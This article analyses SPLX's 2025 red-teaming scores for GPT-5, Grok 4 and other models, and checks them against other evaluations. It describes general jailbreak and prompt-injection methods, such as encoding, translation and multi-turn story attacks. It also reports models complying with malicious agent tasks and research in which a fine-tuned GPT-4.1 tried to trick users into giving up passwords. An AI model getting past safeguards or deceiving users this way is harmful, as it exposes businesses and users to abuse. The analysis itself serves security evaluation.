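# SPLX's 2025 red-teaming reports on GPT-5, Grok 4 and other new AI models

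## Who was SPLX, and how did it score new models?

SPLX was a security company that sold tools for attacking and protecting applications built on large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. In 2025 it also published security scores for new models, often within days of their launch. Its two best-known reports covered Grok 4 and GPT-5. In July, SplxAI's *Grok 4 Without Guardrails?* (2025) declared the new flagship model from Elon Musk's xAI unsuitable for business use unless an application's builder first gave it instructions. In August, SPLX's *GPT-5 Under Fire* (2025) called the raw version of OpenAI's latest model "nearly unusable for enterprise out of the box". Both verdicts were based on scores from 0 to 100 that the company computed from its own automated tests.

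SPLX was a small company that started in 2023 and traded as SplxAI until mid-2025. Its founders were Kristian Kamber, the chief executive, and Ante Gojsalić, according to *SPLX joins forces with Zscaler to secure the future of AI* (2025) by DNV, one of its investors. Kovacs of SecurityWeek reported in *Zscaler Acquires AI Security Company SPLX* that it had raised $9 million in total, including $7 million in a seed round announced in March 2025.

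SPLX's main product, Probe, automatically attacked a customer's chatbot and listed the attacks that got through. Another, Prompt Hardening, rewrote the chatbot's instructions to block those attacks. SPLX also sold runtime guardrails, which are separate software that checks a model's inputs and outputs while an application is in use, and a tool for finding all the AI systems inside a company. SPLX therefore sold ways of raising the scores it gave to models. On 3 November 2025, the cloud-security company Zscaler (2025) announced that it had bought SPLX for an undisclosed price.

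### Red teaming, system prompts and two kinds of attack

Red teaming means attacking a system to find out how it fails. With a chatbot, the attacker mostly writes messages.

The attacker's task depends on how the chatbot works. A bank that wants a support assistant will usually rent a model from a developer such as OpenAI and add a system prompt, which is a set of instructions that an application's builder gives the model before any user message. The system prompt sets the model's role, the subjects it should stay on and what it should keep secret. Users do not normally see it. The model receives both the builder's instructions and the user's message as text, and nothing guarantees that it will always follow the builder's instructions over the user's.

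A jailbreak is a user message or conversation that gets a model to produce what its developer (OpenAI or xAI, for example) trained it to refuse, such as instructions for making a weapon. Prompt injection is text that gets a model to follow an attacker's instructions instead of those of the business that built an application on it, such as a bank. The text can come from the user or from a web page or document that the model reads on the user's behalf. The two overlap in practice, but an injection can succeed without the model producing anything dangerous in itself, for instance by getting it to recite its system prompt.

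### The three configurations

SPLX tested each model under three configurations, and most of its headline findings come from comparing them. In the Grok 4 report, SPLX matched each configuration to a typical user. With "no system prompt", user messages go straight to the model, as they would in a hobbyist's script. The "basic system prompt" is a short set of instructions like those an ordinary software team would give a production chatbot. The "hardened system prompt" is a version rewritten by SPLX's own tool, which the company presented as best practice for large firms.

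SPLX gave inconsistent accounts of where the Basic prompt came from. In the GPT-5 report, it first described the prompt as a minimal, generic safety layer and then, a few lines later, as OpenAI's own internal prompt layer. In *Deepseek-V3.1 AI Red Teaming* (2025), a September report on a Chinese model, SPLX said it had modelled the prompt on the security instructions that software teams in finance usually write. The prompt was more likely generic, since SPLX used a Basic configuration for every developer's models, but none of the three reports includes its text.

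In prompt hardening, the tool rewrites the system prompt to deal with the attacks that succeeded, then tests again, and repeats this until the model resists those attacks. In July 2025 SplxAI told customers to select the kinds of failure they wanted to protect against, paste in their current system prompt and press a button. The tool then returned a new prompt with a list of the changes it had made. One change might stress that the chatbot should never mention or recommend a competitor.

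SplxAI's *The Missing GPT-4.1 Safety Report* (April 2025) prints a full example of a hardened prompt. The company wrote a system prompt for an invented financial adviser to wealthy clients and ran it through the hardening tool. The resulting prompt contains two secrets, an administrator's login and a payment token, which SplxAI planted to test whether a model would reveal them despite being told to protect them "at all costs". Fifteen numbered directives follow. The model must decline anything unrelated to finance, and a sample exchange shows it declining a question about the last Formula 1 race. It must refuse messages that are not in English, mix languages, or are encoded or otherwise non-standard in form. It may link only to the company's own website, and it must never ask a user for personal information.

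These rules help explain what the scores count as failure. A model that answers the Formula 1 question harms nobody, but it has left its assigned task, and SplxAI treated answers to trivia questions and unit conversions as lapses for the same reason. The rules also make the assistant less useful in ways that an attack test does not measure. It refuses clients who write in French, for example, and the prompt tells it to help clients open accounts without asking for personal details, which would be hard to do at a real bank. SplxAI acknowledged that it had been free to concentrate on security, while a real builder would also have to check that the chatbot still did its job.

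SPLX described the same procedure for Grok 4, again with a finance chatbot, but did not publish the prompt. It is therefore unknown whether the later reports used the April prompt or something close to it.

The configurations also differ in which tests they allow. A model without a system prompt has no builder's secrets to leak and no employer whose competitors it should avoid naming. According to SPLX's DeepSeek report, the checks for leaked context and competitor mentions therefore need guiding instructions, and the company did not test the raw model for hallucination (invented facts). SPLX therefore ran a wider set of tests on the Basic configuration than on the raw model. It gave this as the reason DeepSeek-V3.1's security score fell slightly when the Basic prompt was added. Without that explanation, the drop would suggest that the instructions had made the model less safe. The same caution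 applies to every comparison between a raw score and a prompted one.

### How Probe makes and marks a test

The reports of April, July and August 2025 each cite more than 1,000 attack scenarios. For GPT-5, SPLX specified that it tested each configuration against that many. The September report on DeepSeek cites more than 3,000, and Zscaler's 2026 sales brochure, *LLM Benchmarking for AI apps*, cites more than 10,000 for each model.

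According to Zscaler, which now maintains the documentation, generative AI produces these scenarios from a database of known attacks drawn from hacking competitions, open-source data and the company's own research. At least some of that AI comes from OpenAI, one of the developers whose models were tested. Zscaler's *The Next Advancement with OpenAI* states that the former SPLX tool has used OpenAI's technology to generate its attack sequences since early 2024.

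SPLX groups its tests into "probes". Each probe targets one kind of failure, such as context leakage or phishing, and consists of many test cases. According to SPLX's *Test Case Parametrization*, each test case combines a strategy, a "red teamer" and a variation.

The strategy determines how the conversation proceeds. In the simplest strategy, Probe starts a new conversation for every attempt and carries nothing over. Other strategies let it learn from earlier attempts, or begin with ordinary messages and attack later. The red teamer is an instruction that tells the attacking model whom to imitate, such as a skilled adversary or a regular user who stumbles on a weakness. The variation then changes the wording of the message before it is sent, for example by encoding or translating it, to make the attack more effective or get it past a filter. The hardened finance prompt's ban on foreign languages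 and odd formats is aimed at this last step.

A thousand scenarios therefore represent fewer than a thousand separate ideas for an attack, because the same idea can appear many times, under different strategies and in different disguises. Two models may also receive different messages, because a strategy that adjusts to earlier replies will proceed differently with each model.

After the model replies, Probe marks the test "passed" if the attack failed, "failed" if it succeeded, or "error" if the connection broke down. According to SPLX's *Test Case Results*, every result comes with a written explanation tying the model's answer to the rule for that test, such as whether it exposed sensitive information. SPLX did not specify there who or what applies the rule. Some judgements are easy to automate, such as whether an answer contains a planted payment token. Deciding whether a reply is manipulative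 or harmful takes interpretation, so those results depend heavily on the judge's accuracy. Customers could manually change a result from failed to passed, or the reverse. SPLX did not disclose whether its staff reviewed the results behind the public scores in this way.

### From passes and failures to a score

SPLX grouped its probes into four categories, which the GPT-5 report sets out with examples:

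- Security covers jailbreaks, prompt injection and access to sensitive data.
- Safety covers harmful content and the potential for misuse.
- Hallucination and trustworthiness covers invented facts, spam and manipulation.
- Business alignment covers staying within the application's assigned task, for example by declining off-topic requests and not promoting competitors.

SPLX's test categories varied somewhat between reports. The GPT-5 report lists leakage under business alignment and manipulation under trustworthiness, but *Security*, an undated page of SPLX's documentation, lists both as security tests. The Grok 4 report has no column for hallucination, and the April report on GPT-4.1 uses eleven narrower categories without grouping them. Scores with the same label in different reports may therefore cover slightly different tests.

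SPLX weights failures by risk when it turns marked test cases into a category score, so the scores are not simple pass rates, although they look like percentages. According to SPLX's *Model Benchmarks*, each probe has a risk priority, which is the weight SPLX gives to that kind of failure. A failure in a high-priority probe, such as context leakage, lowers that probe's score more, and the probe also counts for more in the category score. SplxAI's *Model Benchmarks*, a copy of the page from August 2025, contains the same rule, so it was in force when the GPT-5 report came out. Neither version gives the weights or a formula.

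A made-up example shows how far such a rule can make a score differ from the share of attacks that a model blocked. Suppose the security category had only two probes, each starting at 100 points, with the following results and penalties.

| Invented probe | Priority | Attacks | Blocked | Points lost per failure | Probe score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Context leakage | High | 100 | 34 | 1.5 | 100 − (66 × 1.5) = 1 |
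| Phishing | Low | 100 | 5 | 1 | 100 − (95 × 1) = 5 |

If the high-priority probe counts three times as much as the other, the category score is (3 × 1 + 1 × 5) ÷ 4 = 2, although the model has blocked 39 of 200 attacks, or 19.5%. The score can also be higher than the percentage blocked. Under the same invented weights, a model that blocked every leakage attack but only 20 of the 100 phishing attacks would score 80, having blocked 60%. SPLX's real weights may produce smaller or larger gaps. The 2.26 that SPLX gave GPT-5 for security without a system prompt was certainly a poor result by the company's standards, but it does not mean that the model blocked 2.26% of attacks.

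The priorities depend on the intended application. SPLX's software offers four default profiles, for public or private chatbots, with or without retrieval-augmented generation, in which the system looks up documents and gives them to the model before it answers. For its benchmarks, SPLX used the profile for a public chatbot without retrieval, which suits a sales assistant on a website. A company building an internal tool that searches its own files would start from different priorities, so the same test results would produce different scores.

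SPLX defines a model's "overall" score in its documentation as a combination of all three configurations, but the GPT-5 report gives a separate overall score for each configuration without explaining how SPLX calculated it.

### What the public could see

Only paying customers could see most of the evidence behind the scores. The public blog posts contained a table of scores, a description of the method and a few examples of bad answers. In April 2025 SplxAI said that the full list of scenarios was its intellectual property.

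On 16 June 2025 SplxAI (2025) launched LLM Benchmarks, a feature for customers on its Professional and Enterprise plans. They could rank models by category and configuration, compare them side by side, request tests of particular models, and open any test case to read the attack and the reply. SPLX's *August 2025* (2025) update let them export all of this and listed 26 newly tested models, including GPT-5. SPLX published reports on only a few models, so its blog posts are a selection the company made from a much larger body of results.

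Neither SPLX nor Zscaler appears to have published a comparable scored report on a new model in 2026. SPLX's *March 2026* (2026) added GPT-5.4 to the customer benchmark, and its *June 2026* (2026) added Claude Fable 5 and Grok 4.3, but neither notice gives scores. Zscaler's *When the Scanner Starts Thinking* discusses tests of new models from Anthropic and OpenAI, though it rates them on how well they find security flaws, not on how well they resist attack.

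## What did SPLX report about Grok 4 and the other models?

xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025, and SplxAI published its scores five days later. Without a system prompt, the model scored almost nothing in any category. With a short set of ordinary instructions, it did well.

| Model | System prompt | Security | Safety | Business alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | None | 33.78 | 18.04 | 0.00 |
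| Grok 4 | None | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.00 |
| Grok 4 | Basic | 90.74 | 98.81 | 86.18 |
| Grok 4 | Hardened | 93.60 | 100.00 | 98.20 |

SplxAI concluded that its hardening tool had made Grok 4 "fully enterprise-ready", but most of the improvement came from the Basic prompt, which added 90.44 points on security and 98.39 on safety. Hardening then added 2.86 and 1.19. The security gain removed nearly a third of the points Grok 4 was still losing, which a bank under constant attack might think worth paying for. Hardening added more to business alignment (12.02 points). SplxAI credits the tool in the report's subtitle with raising alignment to 98%, but shows only further down, in the findings, that the Basic prompt had already raised it to 86%.

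SplxAI compared Grok 4 with OpenAI's GPT-4o only in raw form, without a system prompt. The comparison suggests that Grok 4 depended far more on its builder's instructions. It does not show which model would be safer in a finished product, because SplxAI gave no scores for GPT-4o with a system prompt. The zeros for business alignment mean little because neither raw model had a task to stay within.

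SplxAI's testers easily got raw Grok 4 to produce profanity and dangerous instructions. They used a well-known trick that had been online for more than a year, and it worked on their third test run.

SplxAI also claimed that more than 99% of its prompt injections got raw Grok 4 to follow hostile instructions and leak "restricted data". The scores fit the claim about hostile instructions, but the claim about leaks is hard to interpret. A raw model has no system prompt, so it holds no secrets from a company that builds on it, and SplxAI itself later wrote that it could not fully test for such leaks without a system prompt. The test messages may have contained data that the model was supposed to protect, or "restricted data" may have meant dangerous information that xAI had trained the model to withhold. SplxAI did not explain the phrase or give the number of attempts, so the 99% figure is not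 good evidence that Grok 4 leaks a company's secrets.

### Press coverage and the missing safety report

CyberScoop's *Why skipping security prompting on Grok's newest model is a huge mistake* covered the findings on the day xAI announced "Grok for Government", its offering for US agencies. That day, the Defense Department also named xAI as one of four companies to receive contracts worth up to $200 million each. CyberScoop repeated the claim about leaked data and wrongly treated the Basic prompt's security score as a "success rate". But its reporter noticed that SplxAI's strictest prompt brought only "marginal improvements" on security and safety. The article quotes nobody from xAI and no outside researcher.

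SplxAI opened its report with the antisemitic posts that Grok had written on X earlier that month, and attributed them to Grok 4. Nolan (2025) reported in *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports* that they came from an earlier version, although xAI acknowledged finding similar problems in Grok 4 after its release. FedScoop's *xAI strikes GSA deal for Grok after weeks of speculation* linked the posts to a line apparently added to Grok's system prompt, telling it to "not shy away" from certain claims. If that line caused the posts, they reflect the influence of the system prompt as much as the weakness of the model, since a badly chosen instruction can also make a model behave worse.

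xAI had published no safety report when it launched Grok 4. Nolan asked the company whether one existed and got no answer. Dan Hendrycks, who advises xAI on safety, said that it had tested the model for dangerous capabilities but gave no results. For the first weeks after the launch, anyone who wanted figures on Grok 4's safety therefore had to rely on outsiders such as SplxAI.

### Other tests of Grok 4

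Holistic AI, which sells AI governance and testing services, tested Grok 4 through xAI's public interface for developers. Its *Proactive AI Governance Could’ve Helped the Grok 4 Launch* describes three sets of 100 prompts. People marked every answer as safe or unsafe. Jailbreak prompts drew unsafe answers 90% of the time, openly malicious requests 15%, and plain requests for things like misinformation 11%.

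The jailbreak result supports SplxAI's view that Grok 4 was easy to manipulate, but the other two results make its wording look too strong. SplxAI wrote that a one-sentence message could get the model to produce forbidden content "with no resistance at all", whereas in Holistic AI's test the model handled at least 85% of undisguised requests safely. Holistic AI did not state whether it used a system prompt, and a difference in system prompts might explain some of the gap.

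Promptfoo, another seller of security-testing tools, ran more than 1,600 tests on Grok 4 in 39 categories. Its *Grok 4 Security Report* (2025) gives an average pass rate of 28.2%. Grok 4 failed every test in two collections of prompt injections. Its highest pass rate, 64.44%, was on attempts to make it repeat itself until it leaked training data. The categories include profanity and political bias, so not every failure was dangerous.

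Promptfoo's figures need some care, because the page gives two different pass rates for each of four broad groups of tests. For security and access control, the rates are 50% and 77%. The best result among those tests was 64.44%, so 77% cannot be their average, and the 50% figure is more credible. eWeek's *OpenAI Acquires Cybersecurity Startup Promptfoo to Strengthen AI Agent Security* (2026) reported in March that OpenAI, a competitor of xAI, was buying Promptfoo. OpenAI said it would build Promptfoo's technology into its own platform for businesses. That was eight months after the Grok 4 test, so it is weak grounds for suspecting the result.

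xAI published its own figures on 20 August 2025, and at first sight they contradict all of these. According to xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025), the company wrote a large set of requests for help with serious crimes, translated them into several languages to make thousands of queries, and had another model judge the answers. The version of Grok 4 sold to developers answered 0% of them, to the nearest percentage point. It also answered 0% when xAI added a jailbreak to the user's message, and 1% when the jailbreak was in the system prompt.

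However, xAI obtained these results with a refusal policy and a warning about jailbreaks in the system prompt, so they are closer to SplxAI's Basic configuration than to its raw one. The two companies broadly agree on that configuration. xAI wrote that the policy "greatly reduces response rate on harmful queries", but it did not publish the rates without the policy, so its model card can't be used to check SplxAI's near-zero scores for the raw model. xAI also counted fewer kinds of failure. Its policy covers clear intent to cause severe harm, while SplxAI also penalised off-topic answers and mentions of competitors.

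The card's results are less reassuring for agents, which are models that take actions with software tools. Even with the policy in place and no jailbreak, Grok 4 complied with 14% of the malicious tasks in AgentHarm, a public benchmark. In AgentDojo, which tests whether hostile text can divert an agent from its assigned task, attacks succeeded 2% of the time. xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) reports 30% and 33%, respectively, on the same benchmarks for a later model. xAI may have changed its test set-up, but these figures are no evidence that it had solved the problem in newer versions of Grok.

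Microsoft sold access to Grok 4 through its Azure cloud service, so it had a commercial reason to speak well of the model. But in *Grok 4* (2025), Microsoft warned customers that its evaluations had found the model "less aligned" than others it offered the same way, with lower scores on safety and jailbreak benchmarks. It advised them to combine safety instructions in the system prompt with Microsoft's own content filter. Microsoft sells that filter too, and *Grok 4 is now available in Azure AI Foundry* states that it was on by default and included in the price.

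The US General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates technology purchases for federal agencies and had no security product to sell, also tested Grok 4. FedScoop reported in September 2025 that a GSA safety team had tested the model and that GSA had then judged it usable within the team's guidelines. Federal agencies could buy it for 42 cents. The Wall Street Journal's *Government Agencies Raise Alarm About Use of Elon Musk’s Grok Chatbot* (2026) quoted a GSA report that found "a broader tendency toward unsafe compliance in unguarded configurations". That is very close to SplxAI's finding, and the two GSA judgements are compatible if the approval assumed that agencies would add safeguards.

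### The other four reports

SPLX published four similar reports between April and September 2025. In the first, SplxAI tested OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and compared its failures with those of an older model. Only the later reports used the three configurations. SplxAI's *We Broke Kimi K2, the New Open Model, in Minutes* (2025) compared a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. SPLX's *GLM-4.5. Can It Pass the Enterprise AI Security Test* (2025) covered a model from Z.ai, and the September report covered DeepSeek-V3.1. Each cell below gives the scores with no, Basic and Hardened system prompts, in that order.

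| Model | Security | Safety | Business alignment | SPLX's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 (April) | Not scored | Not scored | Not scored | Switch with caution |
| Kimi K2 (July) | 1.55 / 44.56 / 59.52 | 4.47 / 65.08 / 82.70 | 0.00 / 72.52 / 86.39 | Unfit even when hardened |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (July) | 34.63 / 67.98 / 83.69 | 39.72 / 99.20 / 98.77 | 0.00 / 93.81 / 92.97 | None; used for comparison |
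| GLM-4.5 (August) | 1.64 / 54.11 / 95.48 | 5.37 / 98.94 / 99.86 | 0.48 / 96.41 / 99.82 | Suitable once hardened |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 (September) | 50.42 / 41.07 / 72.60 | 12.26 / 90.35 / 98.53 | 1.58 / 57.74 / 84.53 | Not yet ready |

#### GPT-4.1

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April without a safety report, saying it was not a frontier model. SplxAI expected many companies to replace GPT-4o with it without changing their system prompts, so it tested that change. It ran both models with the hardened finance prompt it had designed for GPT-4o. It then edited the prompt to follow OpenAI's advice for GPT-4.1 and ran both again. Finally, it wrote a new prompt from scratch and tested only GPT-4.1 with it.

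SplxAI's summary and main text give different figures for the first test, which used the unchanged prompt. According to the summary, GPT-4.1 failed more than twice as many tests as GPT-4o with that prompt, and three times as many with the edited one. According to the main text, it failed three times as many even with the unchanged prompt. The "three times" claim is best supported for requests outside the chatbot's intended use, of which GPT-4o completed about 9% and GPT-4.1 nearly 30%. Many of these requests were harmless in themselves, such as trivia questions.

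SplxAI's explanation was that GPT-4.1 follows explicit instructions more literally and is worse at inferring unstated limits. A builder can describe the model's task but cannot list everything it should decline. When SplxAI rewrote the prompt from scratch, GPT-4.1 rejected most of the attacks, which suggests that much of the problem was a poor fit between prompt and model. Dominik Jurinčić, one of the report's authors, told CyberScoop in *Outside experts pick up the slack on safety testing* that his team needed four to five hours to write an effective prompt by hand.

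The press made the result sound more serious than SplxAI had. CyberScoop wrote in its subheading that GPT-4.1 was three times more likely to "bypass security safeguards", where SplxAI had written "go off-topic". AINews presented the tests as similar to research by Owain Evans, whose team had found that GPT-4.1 might try to trick users into revealing passwords after further training on insecure code. SplxAI had tested the model without that training and mainly found that it strayed from its assigned task. An OpenAI spokesperson did not dispute the figures to CyberScoop, but pointed to company policies that reserve the most thorough safety testing for more powerful models and severe harms.

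#### Kimi K2, GLM-4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.1

Raw Kimi K2 and raw GLM-4.5 did almost as badly as raw Grok 4, so near-zero scores were not unique to xAI. Grok 4 looked like an outlier partly because SplxAI's report on it had compared it only with GPT-4o.

In SPLX's own tests, its hardening tool often improved security substantially, but Grok 4 gained unusually little. Compared with the Basic prompt, the tool raised security scores by about 15 points for Kimi K2, 16 for Claude, 32 for DeepSeek-V3.1 and 41 for GLM-4.5. Its effect on safety was much smaller for most models, and Claude's safety and business alignment scores fell by less than a point.

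SPLX's summaries hide this difference by comparing the hardened model with the raw one. For GLM-4.5, SPLX reported that its hardened prompt had raised safety from 5.37 to 99.86, but the Basic prompt alone had reached 98.94. SPLX made the same kind of comparison for DeepSeek-V3.1, and claimed to have "eliminated hallucinations" because the score for hallucination and trustworthiness rose from 7.75 to 100. A perfect score means only that the model passed every test in that category.

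SplxAI's Kimi K2 report contains an error. The company listed as a main finding that Claude with no prompt beat the hardened Kimi K2 on safety, but its own table gives Claude 39.72 and Kimi K2 82.70. It may have meant that Claude beat Kimi K2 when neither had a prompt, which is true.

SPLX judged Kimi K2 unfit for secure business use even after hardening, and advised caution until the model itself improved. It also said DeepSeek-V3.1 needed further strengthening. SPLX set no pass mark in these reports, but it accepted Grok 4 with a hardened security score of 93.60 and rejected DeepSeek-V3.1 with 72.60.

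The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also tested DeepSeek-V3.1, along with two older DeepSeek models. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that the most secure of the three, R1-0528, complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests under a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American models. V3.1 presumably did no better overall. This supports SPLX's unfavourable verdict on V3.1 but fits poorly with the raw security score of 50.42 that SPLX gave it, which was higher than those of GPT-4o and Claude. CAISI was not neutral either. It published its results under a government plan to promote American AI, and the commerce secretary presented them as proof that "American AI dominates".

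Newer models from the same Chinese developers have since done better under attack. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, published in October 2026, compares each model's answers to ordinary test prompts with its answers to jailbreak versions of the same prompts. It found that jailbreaks raised the share of unsafe answers from 11.08% to 18.65% across all the models tested, but the share fell for Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. These two models could still give many unsafe answers despite the fall, but SPLX's verdicts on the 2025 versions are a poor guide to them.

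## What did SPLX report about GPT-5, and did its verdict follow?

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, and SPLX published its scores the next day. Without a system prompt, GPT-5 did almost as badly on security as Grok 4 had in July. Grok 4 had done much better when given ordinary instructions, but GPT-5 still scored poorly with them. OpenAI's older GPT-4o, which SPLX also tested in all three configurations, scored far higher overall than GPT-5 in each.

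| Model | System prompt | Overall | Security | Safety | Business alignment | Hallucination and trustworthiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | None | 11 | 2.26 | 13.57 | 1.74 | Not given |
| GPT-5 | Basic | 57 | 43.27 | 57.15 | 43.06 | 100 |
| GPT-5 | Hardened | 55 | 55.40 | 51.57 | 67.32 | 100 |
| GPT-4o | None | 29 | 81.95 | 20.06 | 0.00 | Not given |
| GPT-4o | Basic | 81 | 52.37 | 94.54 | 72.03 | Not given |
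| GPT-4o | Hardened | 97 | 94.40 | 97.62 | 98.82 | Not given |

SPLX added that GPT-5 still gave harmful answers when testers disguised the text of their requests.

GPT-4o's security score fell by almost 30 points when SPLX added the Basic prompt, probably because of the extra tests that also lowered DeepSeek-V3.1's score. In SPLX's *Can Claude Opus 4.1 Be Secured for Enterprise Use?* (2025), Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 lost about 25 points in the same way. Another reason for caution about GPT-4o's raw security score is that SplxAI had given the same model 33.78 in July.

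### From a low score to "nearly unusable"

SPLX's best-known sentence, that GPT-5's raw model was "nearly unusable for enterprise out of the box", appears below the scores with no argument in between. The verdict follows from the scores only if the tests measure failures that matter to a business, a business using GPT-5 "out of the box" would run it without a system prompt, and scores this low would make the model almost useless to that business.

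The tests only partly meet the first condition. Most businesses would care if a stranger could get their chatbot to explain how to make a weapon, so the security and safety scores are relevant. The business alignment score is not, because a model given no information about a business cannot keep to that business's task. Every raw model in SPLX's published reports scored below 2 in this category, and GPT-5's 1.74 was the second-highest score, behind Claude Opus 4.1's 1.94.

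The assumption about system prompts is weaker still. A business that builds a chatbot normally gives it instructions, and SplxAI itself had linked the raw configuration to hobbyists and misconfigured set-ups. The protections that come with the model also depend on the seller. According to Microsoft's *GPT-5 in Azure AI Foundry*, customers who used the model through Microsoft's cloud got a content filter on every message and answer. SPLX did not name the service it used or mention any filters.

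On the last condition, SPLX set no score below which a model becomes unusable, and it did not measure usefulness. A company could have used raw GPT-5 to summarise documents for its own staff, who would have little reason to attack it. Hostile text hidden in a document might still have diverted the model, so the company would have needed to take care, but that risk does not show that the model was nearly unusable.

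SPLX has a reasonable case for testing raw models. Some applications are misconfigured, and the first item on its checklist for companies is whether anyone has attacked the raw model. A raw test also shows how much protection the developer's training provides on its own. If an attacker gets a chatbot to ignore its system prompt, that training may be the only protection left.

SPLX's findings therefore support the narrower claim that companies should not rely on GPT-5's built-in protections alone. SPLX came close to this claim when it called the model "not enterprise-ready by default" in its closing heading.

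The famous sentence leaves out the scores with a system prompt, which are more worrying for a business. With the Basic prompt, GPT-5 had the lowest safety and business alignment scores of any model in SPLX's published reports. With the hardened prompt, it was last in security as well. The tests varied somewhat between reports, so these rankings are approximate, but GPT-4o scored much higher on what SPLX described as the same test suite. If SPLX's tests were sound, they gave a company with a working GPT-4o chatbot a good reason not to switch to GPT-5 straight away.

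### Where the summary and the table disagree

In its summary, SPLX wrote that its hardening tool "brings GPT-5 to enterprise-grade safety levels", especially for business alignment and security. Compared with the Basic prompt, the tool raised security by 12 points and business alignment by 24, but safety fell from 57.15 to 51.57 and the overall score fell from 57 to 55. SPLX had declared Kimi K2 unfit for secure business use even though its hardened scores were higher than GPT-5's in all three categories, so by that standard hardened GPT-5 was also unfit.

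By SPLX's figures, a company would have done better to keep GPT-4o with ordinary instructions, which scored 81 overall, than to harden GPT-5. Later in the post, SPLX acknowledged that hardening was not enough and also recommended its own runtime guardrails, but it gave no results for GPT-5 with them switched on.

The scores do not fully support two other claims. SPLX said the Basic prompt "massively" improved trust and the handling of hallucinations, but it published no raw score in that category to compare with the Basic prompt's 100. It also called GPT-4o the "most robust model" in its tests, although hardened GLM-4.5 scored slightly higher than hardened GPT-4o for security, safety and business alignment.

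SPLX describes the Basic prompt as both a generic layer and OpenAI's own, and this matters more here than in the other reports. If OpenAI wrote the prompt, the safety score of 57.15 counts against OpenAI's product. If SPLX wrote it, the score shows how GPT-5 behaved with one short prompt from a security company, and another builder's prompt might have scored higher or lower.

SPLX also did not specify which GPT-5 it tested. Microsoft listed four models under that name: a full reasoning model, two smaller reasoning models, and a chat model. Reasoning models work through a problem before answering, and developers could set how much reasoning they did. In ChatGPT, OpenAI's software chose between a quick model and a slower one for each question. SPLX described this switching in its introduction and later mocked GPT-5's "reasoning" upgrades, but it did not state whether reasoning was on during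 its tests.

### How the press reported the scores

SecurityWeek's *Red Teams Jailbreak GPT-5 With Ease, Warn It’s ‘Nearly Unusable’ for Enterprise* paired SPLX's scores with a separate jailbreak by NeuralTrust, another AI security company, which used a story developed over several messages to lead the model to a forbidden answer. The two results don't confirm each other, because NeuralTrust showed only that one such attack could work, not how often attacks succeed. NeuralTrust also said it attacked the chat model, which may not be the one SPLX tested. SC Media's *GPT-5 jailbreaks reported despite OpenAI’s new safety-training method* added a third company, Tenable, which reported a jailbreak within 24 hours of the launch. These reports leave little doubt that people could jailbreak GPT-5. SPLX's more distinctive claims were that GPT-5 failed very often and that GPT-4o was safer.

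Several outlets treated SPLX's scores as the percentage of attacks blocked. Security Boulevard's *It Took a Day for SPLX, NeuralTrust to Jailbreak OpenAI’s GPT-5* reported that GPT-5 failed 89% of the time without a system prompt, 43% with the basic one and 45% with the hardened one. These figures are the overall scores subtracted from 100, but they are not failure rates because SPLX weighted failures by risk. iHLS's *Security Testing Reveals Major Vulnerabilities in GPT-5’s Default Configuration* made the same mistake and also presented the overall score of 11 as a security score. It called the testing "independent" but did not mention that SPLX sold the kind of protection the article recommended.

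United Nations University's *AI Social Engineering* misreports one of SPLX's figures. It states that GPT-5 failed 43% of business alignment tests even with basic safety measures, but 43.06 was SPLX's score in that category, and higher scores are better. If the score was a percentage of tests passed, the failure rate would have been about 57%. The article appears to have presented the score as a failure rate, though it may instead have used the 43% that comes from subtracting the overall score from 100. It also describes the Basic prompt as ChatGPT's standard safety instructions, a stronger claim than SPLX's own confusing wording.

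CyberScoop's *Guess what else GPT-5 is bad at?* (2025) gave the raw security score as 2.4%, but SPLX's post gives 2.26. SC Media also printed 2.4%, and it printed 43.4% where the post has 43.27. Two newsrooms are unlikely to have made the same mistake independently, so the figures may have come from SPLX or from an earlier version of its post. The differences are too small to affect the verdict.

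CyberInsider attributed the Basic prompt to OpenAI and wrote that GPT-4o beat GPT-5 in every category. GPT-4o did so in every category except raw business alignment, where GPT-5 scored 1.74 and GPT-4o scored zero, but that comparison is meaningless. SecureWorld's *GPT-5 Under the Microscope* (2025) was more careful and noted that safety had dipped with the hardened prompt. It quoted executives from four other security companies, who discussed the general risks of new models but described no tests of their own.

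### What Microsoft and OpenAI said

Microsoft praised GPT-5's safety on launch day, before SPLX published anything. Sarah Bird, its chief product officer for responsible AI, wrote in an announcement for cloud customers that the company's red team had found "one of the strongest safety profiles of any OpenAI model", as good as or better than that of o3, an earlier reasoning model. In a second announcement, Microsoft limited the finding to the GPT-5 reasoning model and listed malware generation and automated fraud among the attacks tested. Neither announcement includes figures, and Microsoft was selling access to GPT-5, so its praise is weak evidence against SPLX.

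In its reply to CyberScoop, OpenAI did not dispute SPLX's figures. A spokesperson said the company had tested GPT-5 on StrongREJECT, a benchmark from UC Berkeley researchers that measures resistance to jailbreaks. According to SC Media, GPT-5's results in the system card, OpenAI's safety report on the model, were comparable with those of o3 and GPT-4o. OpenAI's test therefore did not show the collapse that SPLX reported, but it did not show GPT-5 to be clearly safer than GPT-4o either. The card also cites more than 9,000 hours of work by over 400 outside testers, but those figures don't measure how well the model did.

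Ante Gojsalić, SPLX's technology chief, told CyberScoop that his team had expected GPT-5 to do better and had found it "terrible". He suggested that developers compete mainly on coding, mathematics and science, and that OpenAI and Microsoft had "probably" chosen safety tests of little relevance to industry. He has a point about StrongREJECT, which does not test whether a bank's assistant sticks to banking. But malware and fraud are relevant to industry. StrongREJECT also tests jailbreaks, which were part of SPLX's security category, so the choice of topic alone cannot explain the gap.

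### Other evidence on GPT-5 and GPT-4o

OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in the summer of 2025 and published the results on 27 August. The tests included GPT-4o but not GPT-5. OpenAI (2025) used a version of StrongREJECT with 60 forbidden questions, each disguised or framed in about 20 ways. An automatic grader rated how harmful the answers were, and the main score covered only the most harmful tenth of the attempts. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which do not reason before answering, complied much more often than the reasoning models from both companies.

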